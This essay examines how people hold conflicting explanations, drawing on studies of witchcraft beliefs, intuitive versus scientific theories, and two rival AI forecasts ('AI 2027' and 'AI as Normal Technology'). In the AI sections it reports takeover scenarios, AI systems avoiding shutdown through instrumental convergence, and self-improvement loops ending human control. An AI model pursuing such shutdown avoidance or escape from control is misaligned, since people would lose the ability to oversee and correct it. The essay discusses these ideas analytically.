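The order of the trades matters too. If Mei bought the ticket at lunch for $2 and sold it to a hopeful uncle the next Sunday for $40, the same habit would earn her $38 for certain, but that wouldn't be evidence that she was thinking well. She could also avoid the sure loss by settling on 90% and telling everyone that, even if the figure had nothing to do with her brother. The calculation shows that her two prices don't fit together, but it doesn't settle which one she should change.

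### Why a limited mind might keep its beliefs apart

An ideal reasoner with instant access to everything it knew would have little reason to keep two figures, but people don't have that access. Elga and Rayo compare memory to a telephone book, where it is easy to look up a number by name but very slow to look up a name by number. Early computer hackers therefore prized "reverse" phone books, which contained the same entries sorted by number. Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people who can spell "dreamt" still have to search for the answer.

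Mei may have a similar problem. On Sunday she could say whether her brother likes his job if someone asked, but nobody does, and the fact doesn't occur to her when she thinks about the restaurant. It would be unfair to say she is ignoring evidence, if that means seeing it and refusing to consider it. The same may be true of her habit of switching. She could describe it accurately to a friend and still forget it at dinner, when remembering it would be most useful.

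Keeping beliefs apart can also stop unreliable ones from affecting the rest. Egan argues that a person who sometimes forms beliefs badly may be better off this way, because having one fragment that fits the evidence is better than being wrong everywhere. Suppose Mei is easily swayed by confident people, such as her colleagues. If she forced herself to have a single opinion, she might adopt theirs and lose what her parents know about how her brother has acted in past family crises.

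This defense depends on the right beliefs coming to mind in the right place. As Egan notes, a driver in Baltimore does not need to think about the streets of New Brunswick, so it is efficient to leave those beliefs unused. It would be disastrous if the driver could recall each city's streets only while driving in the other. Mei's two sets of beliefs, however, are about the same brother. Which set comes to mind depends on who she is with, and that has no bearing on what he will do. If her parents ask her on a Sunday whether to renew the restaurant's lease for five years, she will base her advice on a 40% chance. If they telephone her with the same question at lunch the next day, she will base it on a 2% chance.

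## Whether findings about cultures apply to theories

Mei's two estimates conflict because they are about the same brother and the same year. Most of what people learn from a culture doesn't conflict so directly. Children pick up the idea that groups act as units from the way their relatives talk, usually without hearing an argument for it, and the idea is compatible with individuals acting too. A theory makes explicit claims, some of which rule out another theory's claims. For example, anyone who accepts that the Earth goes around the sun has to deny that the sun goes around the Earth. Evidence that people switch between cultures may therefore be a poor guide to how they handle two theories. Studies of people who have two explanations for the same event are more relevant.

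### Illness, biology and witchcraft

*The Coexistence of Natural and Supernatural Explanations Across Cultures and Development* (Legare, Evans and colleagues, 2012) reviews research on how people explain illness, death and the origin of species. It starts with the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's 1937 account of the Azande, a Central African people. The Azande knew that termites eat granary supports and that people sit under granaries to escape the heat. They used witchcraft to explain why a granary collapsed just when particular people were sitting under it.

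The most detailed evidence comes from South Africa, where Legare and Susan Gelman studied explanations of AIDS. In two studies, 366 Sesotho-speaking children and adults heard stories about people with AIDS and judged several explanations for each, with the option to accept all or none. People of every age accepted biological explanations, and 47% of five-year-olds, 34% of 15-year-olds and all of the adults accepted bewitchment for at least one story. The adults knew how the virus spreads, so ignorance doesn't explain their answers.

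Many participants used both biology and bewitchment to explain the same illness, though someone could accept biology for one story and bewitchment for another. Legare and colleagues describe three ways of combining the two explanations.

| How the explanations fit together | Example | Participants who did this at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Each explains different cases ("target-dependent") | "Witchcraft can cause a disease that looks like AIDS" | 26% |
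| Both apply, but the person doesn't say how they are related ("synthetic") | "It might be witchcraft and having unprotected sex" | 57% |
| Each has its own role in one causal story ("integrated") | "A witch can put you in the way of viruses and germs" | 38% |

The percentages add up to more than 100, so some people combined the explanations in more than one way. In the integrated version, which is coherent but false, the virus causes the illness and witchcraft explains why this person met someone infected or took a foolish risk.

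Legare and Gelman also tested whether people switch between biological and witchcraft explanations. They varied the details in the stories and asked adolescents and adults to explain the illness in their own words. Participants mostly gave biological explanations when the details suggested neither cause, but mostly gave witchcraft explanations when a character had been ungenerous or someone was jealous.

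For someone who believes in witchcraft, a neighbor's jealousy is evidence about what caused an illness, so it differs from a cue like a picture of the Great Wall. A believer who thinks of witchcraft after hearing about the jealousy hasn't switched frames, just as a doctor who thinks of Lyme disease after hearing about a tick bite hasn't. Studies of beliefs about death come closer to showing frame switching. After a story about doctors, children and adults were more likely to say that a dead person's body and mind had stopped working, and after a story that featured a religious figure or ceremony, they were more likely to say that some functions continued. A priest at the bedside isn't evidence about what happens after death, so the priest probably affected which account came to mind.

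### Early theories beneath scientific ones

The adults in South Africa accepted both explanations, but other research concerns people who have given up a theory, such as the childhood idea that air is nothing. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as possible. The statements covered five concepts in each of ten subjects, including astronomy, evolution, fractions and germs. Each concept had four statements of the same form.

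| Statement | According to intuition | According to science |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks are composed of matter | True | True |
| Numbers are composed of matter | False | False |
| Fire is composed of matter | True | False |
| Air is composed of matter | False | True |

Bonar reports in *Science Fact or Fiction* that students were slower and less accurate in all ten subjects when science and intuition disagreed. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* puts the average delay at almost half a second, and the conflict appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts. These results suggest that learning science does not erase the earlier theory. If it did, students should find "air" no harder than "rocks".

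*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), an earlier version of the study, gives fuller figures for 65 students. They judged about 84% of statements correctly, in 3.3 seconds on average, when science and intuition agreed, and 63%, in 3.8 seconds, when the two disagreed. The delay remained when the researchers counted only correct answers, which suggests that the students still had the old intuitive theory without endorsing it, and needed time to reject its answer.

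Another explanation is that people learn counterintuitive facts less securely, so these facts come to mind more slowly even if nothing competes with them. Some of the results fit this. In the 2011 study, students got only about half of the conflicting statements about evolution and mechanics right, as they would by guessing, so many may never have learned those theories properly. Two replies appear in Scientific American. The students who scored best overall were especially slow on conflicting statements, although well-learned facts should come quickly. In another study, biology professors took longer to classify plants as alive than to classify animals as alive, though they almost certainly knew that plants are alive.

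Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, repeated the experiment with 104 students and 48 older adults, most of whom had learned the science decades earlier. The delay averaged 0.36 seconds for the students and 0.69 seconds for the older adults. The older adults responded more slowly to every kind of statement, which probably explains part of the difference, but the extra decades hadn't removed the conflict.

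The older group included ten science professors. Their delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for people who weren't professors. The differences weren't statistically significant, but with only ten scientists the study could easily have missed a benefit of expertise. The professors also judged statements far outside their own fields, and a geologist may think about germs no more often than a historian does. *Science Education Helps Suppress Naïve Science Thinking*, a study of 167 adults, found that people with more science education were better at suppressing intuitive answers, while general education made no such difference.

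Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, list further studies that found the same pattern in subjects including chemistry, geometry and algebra. The finding that people are slower when science and intuition disagree is therefore much better established than the effect of cultural pictures. How to interpret it is less certain, since Shtulman and Harrington acknowledge that the conflict might be between separate beliefs, such as "coats produce heat", rather than whole theories. They favor theories because the delay appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every subject, but a person with many separate mistaken beliefs would show the same delays.

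In studies that Shtulman and Harrington describe, people with Alzheimer's disease often said that the sun is alive and plants are not, as young children do, even when they had plenty of time to answer. The disease may have exposed a theory they had kept since childhood. But they could also have formed it again, because the sun still appears to move and plants still appear not to. Everyday phrases like "sunrise" and "warm coat" also reinforce intuitive theories. An intuitive theory may therefore persist less because people remember it from childhood than because daily experience keeps reinforcing it, as living in a country reinforces its culture.

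Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, argue that people keep intuitive theories mainly because they are useful. To explain a giraffe's long neck with an intuitive theory of evolution, a person only has to think of how the neck helps the giraffe. The scientific explanation also requires facts about the giraffe's ancestors, their genes and the disadvantages of a long neck, which the person may not know. Shtulman and Lombrozo compare this to how people who know several languages go back to a weaker one for tasks they first learned in it.

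### How far the comparison with biculturals holds

The comparison is stronger when one theory is intuitive and the other scientific, because people learn such theories much as they learn two cultures. Children form ideas about heat and life from what they see and how adults talk, much as they absorb a culture. They then learn science in a classroom, as many Hong Kong students learned about Western culture. The comparison is weaker when someone learns both theories as an adult through explicit argument, as most people learn about AI risk. However, an explanation doesn't have to be learned early to coexist with another. Legare and colleagues report that almost all six-year-olds in one study said the dead can no longer do anything, while more than a third of young adolescents thought some form of existence might continue. These adolescents had added a religious account to a biological one. But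 they had probably heard the religious account from people around them for years, which is closer to absorbing a culture than to studying a theory.

The evidence on what cues each explanation is mixed. The stories about doctors and priests strengthen the comparison between cultures and theories, but a direct test with intuitive and scientific theories weakens it. Shtulman and Young showed 100 students a picture for two seconds before each statement about life or matter. Some students saw scientific images, such as diagrams of forces, others saw everyday ones, such as dumbbells, and a third group saw only a cross. Scientific images raised the odds of a correct answer by about half. Everyday images should have lowered accuracy if they brought out the intuitive theory, but they didn't. Scientific images also didn't help reliably more with counterintuitive statements, so they may have made students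 more careful in general. Shtulman and Young doubt this, because everyday images should then have made students less careful.

The persistent delay is also a problem for the comparison, at least if biculturals use one frame at a time. In their other experiment, Shtulman and Young gave 138 students a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter. The lesson reduced the accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements from 10 percentage points to 4, but it didn't shorten the delay any more than practice did. If the lesson had switched students from the intuitive frame to the scientific one, the delay should have shrunk or disappeared. Apparently both answers still came to mind, and the lesson helped students choose between them.

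Most beliefs about scientific topics aren't tied to identity the way cultures are, which weakens the comparison. Few people feel loyal to the idea that coats produce heat, or worry about betraying their family by giving it up. Such ideas persist anyway, so two explanations can coexist without two identities. But findings about felt conflict and contrast responses probably don't apply to them. Religious explanations are more like cultures in this respect. Legare and colleagues report that members of Christian fundamentalist families were more likely than others to endorse creationism and much less likely to accept that species share ancestors. *The Coexistence Problem* (2011) notes that the surrounding culture heavily reinforces supernatural explanations in some environments. A church may be one of them, and a member who rejects creationism may have to disagree with everyone else there.

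Whether two explanations answer the same question matters more than whether they come from cultures or theories. Center for Humans and Nature's *How People Use Science and the Supernatural to Explain Traumatic Events* suggests that science often explains how something happened and the supernatural explains why. The Azande explained the collapse of the granary in this way. In the fish task, a fish's own aims and group pressure could likewise both affect where it swims. The comparison with biculturals is stronger when theories divide up a question like this, because a person can move between them without contradiction. If both theories answer the same question, a person who alternates between them is wrong at least part of the time, which makes the comparison weaker.

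People can sometimes turn the second situation into the first. In a study of highly educated visitors to natural history museums, 22% were creationist about humans but not about other species. Pope John Paul II divided the question differently, holding that the human body evolved but God created the soul. Both divisions remove an open contradiction, but fossils and genes are evidence against a separate origin for human bodies and have little bearing on claims about souls.

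Cultures differ most from theories in whether evidence can settle disagreements between them. No observation could settle how much say parents should have in whom their children marry, though facts about the consequences may help. People who hold two theories can work out what each predicts and check. They therefore have less excuse than bicultural people for leaving a disagreement unresolved, and they needn't lose part of their identity by settling on one theory.

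Evidence often fails to settle a conflict between theories. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* describes seven ways in which scientists and students respond to results that contradict their theory, and six of them discount the results to protect it. In South Africa, education programs told people that witchcraft doesn't cause AIDS. Legare and colleagues suggest that people reacted to this message with the idea that witchcraft can cause an illness that only looks like AIDS. This idea lets people accept what doctors say about the virus and still blame a witch for a particular death, and no blood test could prove them wrong.

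People may have reason to keep using a theory even after they accept the evidence against it. Shtulman and Lombrozo give the example of people who think a thermostat works like a valve, so that turning it further lets in more heat. They are wrong, but they may manage a drafty house better than someone who understands thermostats and forgets about the drafts. The mistake becomes a problem when the thermostat breaks and they try to repair it.

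## Holding and integrating two accounts of AI risk

Two essays from April 2025 give well-known rival accounts of where AI is heading, and some people know both well enough to argue for either. In one, AI changes the world over decades, as electricity did, while in the other it takes over AI research within a few years and soon outdoes people at almost everything. Both cover the same technology and much of the same period, so their predictions can conflict as directly as Mei's two estimates of what her brother will do.

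### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the gradual account, *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent species.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A long chain of causes connects a better model to a changed economy, and companies, workers and governments can intervene at many points. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides this chain into four stages: models improve, companies turn them into products, early users learn how to work with the products, and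 organizations rebuild themselves around the technology. The last stage takes decades. Factory owners, for example, first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and left the rest of the factory unchanged, which didn't work. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity allowed a different layout, built around the assembly line.

People who accept this account give most weight to the history of technology and to how AI performs in use. Narayanan points out that an AI agent with a score of 70% might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task. A business can rely on the first kind of agent but not the second. His team measured reliability separately from accuracy and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply.

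In 2026 Narayanan paid more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He now says the framework holds unless something like this makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. But in a September note, he wrote that a fully closed loop, with no human bottleneck left, could end people's control over AI. He called it a better target for regulation than computing power.

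### A rapid takeoff

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, a fictional company's AI systems learn to do the company's programming and then its research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence soon follows. The scenario has two endings, which Rodriguez and Cox summarize as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

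This account assumes that sufficiently capable AI can remove most obstacles to further progress. Its supporters also worry more about alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without solving alignment, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

People who accept this account give most weight to measured trends and to forecasters' records. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander recommends Kokotajlo as a forecaster because Kokotajlo's 2021 essay reads like a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the essay's technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but say that its predictions about society mostly weren't, as Kokotajlo has conceded. The essay therefore supports either camp, depending on whether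 a reader thinks the technical or the social predictions matter.

The AI Futures Project now forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the group moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated that events were unfolding at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. AI's contribution to speeding up AI research lagged much further behind that scenario.

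The update's simplest model starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that they now work at 2 times their unaided speed, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times the unaided speed. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. This result depends heavily on the starting point. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 4 times in an internal survey, which would shorten the wait to about 13 months. A study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found a speedup as low as 1.04 times, which would lengthen the wait to more than three and a half years, although METR thought its figures were probably too low.

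These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, but the group does not want that. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came within a decade.

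They disagreed about how likely that is. In the statement, published by Asterisk, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think no company can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit its pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

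The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. For example, both camps thought that AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of which camp is right.

### How experts hold these views

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Many experts may therefore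 not know the second view well enough to switch to it, though some may know an idea without knowing its name.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025) asked experts to divide their probability among scenarios for 2030. On average they gave 23% to a rapid scenario, 28% to a slow one, and about half to something in between. The averages don't show whether individual experts are uncertain. The average for the rapid scenario could be 23% if every expert gave it about that chance, or if about a quarter of them were almost sure of it and the rest almost ruled it out.

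*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), an earlier study by the same institute, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. They spent weeks debating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe disaster.

| Median probability | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
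| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap stayed so wide. The participants also searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them closer. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close about 5% of the gap. Like the workshop, this suggests that the two sides mainly disagree about what happens later.

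None of these studies shows whether anyone alternates between the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor describe something closer to switching. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, which they found strange, because they predict slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly. Some readers may have been responding to the mood around one product, much as a bicultural person might respond to a picture. Perceived consensus may also have influenced the AI Futures Project's update. Kokotajlo openly says that he chose a doubling time of five months, longer than the survey data implied, partly out of deference to researchers he respects, which is a sensible use of their opinions.

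### A test for someone fluent in both

Suppose Rosa advises a foundation on AI grants and has worked with people from both camps. Researchers could find out whether she alternates between the two accounts by asking her about a claim that both camps understand in the same way, such as "Before 2030, an outside auditor will confirm that a leading AI company has gone three months without a person choosing any of its AI experiments."

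The researchers would first check that Rosa is fluent in both frameworks. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which a person answers questions as a supporter of a view they may reject, and real supporters try to spot the impostor. Rosa would take this test for each framework. Passing would show that she possesses the framework, because she knows when to use its arguments and what its supporters find obvious. It wouldn't show that she endorses it, since a good debate coach or novelist could pass too. The skeptics and worried experts in the 2024 study could explain each other's arguments without accepting them. The journalist Derek Thompson likewise calls the "normal technology" essay one of the wisest things written about AI, then asks what happens if it's wrong and sets out the case for superintelligence, and someone who read only the second half might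 well mistake his position.

A few weeks later Rosa would read a briefing and prepare to discuss it with a panel. The researchers would randomly choose a panel of either AI forecasters or economists who study how technologies spread. They would separately choose the briefing's vocabulary, describing the same facts in terms of "takeoff" and "uplift" or of "adoption" and "deployment". Before meeting the panel, Rosa would give her probability on a form the panel would never see, and estimate what a typical member of each camp would say. She would then give the panel her answer. After a month she would repeat the exercise with the other panel and the other vocabulary.

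| View of switching | Rosa's private probability | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Two frames take turns | Moves toward the framework that the cue brought to mind | Vocabulary has an effect even when the panel stays the same |
| Perceived consensus | Moves toward what she thinks the panel believes | People who think the camps are further apart move more |
| Pleasing an audience | Stays the same | Her answer to the panel changes |
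| One blended frame | Stays the same | Her answer to the panel stays the same too |
| Felt conflict between the camps | May move away from the framework that the cue brought to mind | People who feel no such conflict move toward it |
| Connected reasoning | Stays the same if she has time to think | She can say what evidence would change it |

Asking Rosa separately what each camp believes helps show whether a change in her own answer comes from a change in her idea of the camps. If her answer rises from 5% to 20% in the company of *AI 2027* supporters, but she thinks throughout that they would say 40%, her idea of them hasn't changed. She is either relying on it more or thinking with their framework.

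Finding enough people like Rosa would be difficult. With 40 people who each answer under both conditions, the study would have a 90% chance of detecting an average shift about half the standard deviation of the individual shifts. To have the same chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of that standard deviation, it would need more than 260 people.

None of the surveys and collaborations described above ran this test. The 2024 study came closest to the test's first step, because participants summarized views they rejected, but it did not randomly assign them audiences or vocabularies.

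### Combining the two probabilities

Suppose Rosa gives the auditor's claim a probability of 0.40 if the *AI 2027* account is right and 0.02 if the normal technology account is right. These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't give probabilities. If Rosa alternates between the accounts, she will say 0.40 to the forecasters and 0.02 to the economists, and anyone who bets with her at both meetings can profit from the difference, as with Mei.

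Instead, she can ask how likely each account is to be right. If she gives *AI 2027* a weight of 0.3 and normal technology a weight of 0.7, her probability is

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.134.

She can give this answer to both panels. She can also update it in a consistent way. Suppose she learns something that had a probability of 0.6 if *AI 2027* is right and 0.2 if normal technology is right. She multiplies each weight by the matching probability, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. *AI 2027* now has 0.18 out of a total of 0.32, so its weight rises to 0.56. If the evidence doesn't change the estimate within either framework, her probability for the auditor's claim becomes

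0.56 × 0.40 + 0.44 × 0.02 = 0.23.

That condition may not hold. News about faster AI research could make *AI 2027* more likely and also raise the probability of the auditor's claim under *AI 2027*. Rosa may also have misjudged how much the news would surprise each camp, or both accounts may be wrong.

| Change to the example | Probability after the news |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| The estimate within *AI 2027* rises from 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.29 |
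| The news had a probability of 0.5, not 0.2, if normal technology is right | 0.15 |
| A fifth of the initial weight goes to "neither", with an estimate of 0.10 and a probability of 0.4 for the news | 0.20 |

### What averaging leaves out

The average is useful in practice, but it isn't an integrated view of AI. Rosa has no account of how the world works in which the chance is 13%. David Lewis sorted out his map of Princeton by using a belief that his two fragments shared to work out which way the street and the railroad really ran, rather than by averaging their directions. To do something similar, Rosa would need shared claims, agreed evidence, conditions under which each causal story applies, and one rule for making decisions.

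**Shared claims.** The camps often use the same words for different things. Narayanan says that "recursive self-improvement" can mean a program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps the ones that help, which is decades-old technology, or a system that replaces the world's entire community of AI researchers. He and Kapoor count the tools people use as part of human ability, so better AI also makes humans more capable. Someone who compares AI with an unaided human brain is asking a different question. Claims also need dates and conditions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines "powerful AI" more precisely so that the prediction can be tested, then gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. Rosa should likewise specify whether the claim about the auditor still counts if a government bans this kind of research, since the AI Futures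 Project's forecasts assume no such slowdown.

The camps would have to agree, before a result comes in, on how much it should count. Kokotajlo and his co-authors see some benchmarks of AI research as important evidence about how soon AI will automate that research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how easy the real work is to automate. The camps would also have to agree on how much weight to give surveys of AI companies' staff. Kokotajlo uses one, after allowing for bias, to estimate how fast coding is speeding up. But METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the survey framed its questions.

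**Conditions for each story.** In the joint statement, both camps say that automating one part of a process moves the bottleneck to another part, and that workers can usually shift to tasks AI can't do. This stops being true once AI can do the remaining tasks too. Rosa could therefore use the normal technology account wherever people still do some essential part of the work, and consider the rapid account where AI can do all of it. This rule would score high on integrative complexity because it depends on the work, not on whom Rosa is talking to. She would still have to decide how close AI research is to that point. Narayanan expects humans to remain essential for work that falls between well-defined tasks, while supporters of *AI 2027* expect AI to learn that work as well.

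**One decision rule.** Rosa can't choose grants from probabilities alone, because she also needs to estimate how much good or harm each grant would do under each account. Suppose a campaign to delay advanced AI would do 30 units of good if *AI 2027* is right, because safety researchers would have more time. If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, it would do 15 units of harm, because people would lose the benefits of AI and the experience of using it. With a weight of 0.3 on *AI 2027* and 0.7 on *AI as Normal Technology*, the expected value is 9 − 10.5 = −1.5, so she shouldn't fund the campaign. The value becomes positive once the weight on *AI 2027* passes one third. Rosa can write down that threshold before she meets people from either camp, so that enjoying their company doesn't give her a reason to change the grant.

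Some decisions don't need a threshold. Both camps support outside audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and both oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems. Rosa can fund work on any of these without deciding which camp is right.

### Reading one result with both frameworks

On November 5, 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave Rosa real evidence to consider. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If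 the causes are additive, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Someone who accepts *AI 2027* can see this as the start of the feedback loop. AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, and the better AI should speed up that research further.

Someone who accepts the normal technology account can believe METR's estimate and draw a different conclusion from it. AI companies can most easily train models to do well-specified tasks, and better models are only the first of Narayanan's four stages. In his September note responding to Anthropic's own data on how much of its research is led by AI, he warned against treating task automation, faster progress, self-improvement and an intelligence explosion as the same thing. METR's estimate is evidence of faster progress, but it doesn't show that self-improvement or an intelligence explosion will follow.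 He also pointed to software engineering, where AI now writes almost all the code at many companies but the benefits to the software's users remain unclear.

A joint reading has to explain more than either of these does, including the difference between companies. METR's main measure put Anthropic's rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration may not be real.

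The joint reading must also yield predictions. Suppose half of a researcher's time goes to coding and the other half to work that only people can do. Even instant coding would then at most double the pace of research. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total code output only up to a limit. If Anthropic's pace stays near 2x while AI takes on more of the tasks, people are probably still the bottleneck, as Narayanan expects. If it rises to 4x and then 8x, AI is probably removing the bottlenecks, as *AI 2027* predicts.

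How much METR's estimate should change Rosa's mind now depends on how likely it was under each account. In their joint statement, the two camps predicted that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", until strong AGI arrives. They didn't say whether a doubling would be dramatic. If the estimate had a probability of 0.6 under *AI 2027* and 0.2 under normal technology, Rosa's weight on *AI 2027* should rise from 0.30 to 0.56. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their view allows for rapid progress in AI's abilities. With 0.5 in place of 0.2, the weight rises only to 0.34, barely above her threshold for funding the delay. Using 0.5 seems fairer to what they wrote before the result, though it also means that rapid progress in the laboratory can never be strong evidence against their account.

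Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to go public. He says Anthropic commissioned it, although Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Rosa can discount the estimate for these reasons if she would have discounted a finding of no acceleration equally.

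Claiming that AI speeds up research is different from claiming that it increases danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Reasons to keep the frameworks separate

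Narayanan and Kapoor advise against looking for a middle ground. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe the two accounts as coherent worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence. Someone who combines parts of each may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For example, a person might expect strong AGI in 2035 because of *AI 2027*, but expect it to spread slowly because electricity did. Electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories and retrain workers, but strong AGI could do much of that work itself. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

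This is a good argument against a compromise, but not against giving each account a weight. Rosa's weights of 0.3 and 0.7 leave both accounts as their supporters describe them, and she can raise one weight almost to 1 if events show the other account is wrong.

The accounts may also depend on each other less than the warning suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say elsewhere in the same guide that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Rosa could agree that AI will take decades to change most workplaces and still worry that AI companies will lose control of their own systems long before that. She would need to explain why the barriers that slow AI down in a hospital don't protect an AI company. One obvious candidate is that the company can give its own AI access to its computers without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

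A better reason to keep the accounts separate is that someone who combines them too early can explain any result afterward, calling a slow year "normal" and a fast one "takeoff". People who work within one framework also tend to develop it further. The AI Futures Project built a detailed model of research speed because its members think research speed matters most, and Narayanan's team measured reliability because its members think deployment matters most. A group whose members all gave the two accounts equal weight might not have done either.

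Translating between the two accounts is also hard, and doing it badly can be worse than not trying. Scott Alexander considers recursive self-improvement central to the disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly mentioned it. Their reason was that they don't think it would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. They decided against a point-by-point reply to Alexander because they thought they would probably talk past him in turn. Instead, they offered moderated conversations in which each side can ask basic questions before anything becomes public.

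Rosa could keep the two accounts separate when she makes predictions and combine them when she makes grants. Each January she would write two lists of forecasts for the year, one based on each account, and ask a supporter of that account to correct the list. In December she would score both lists and adjust the weight she gives each account.
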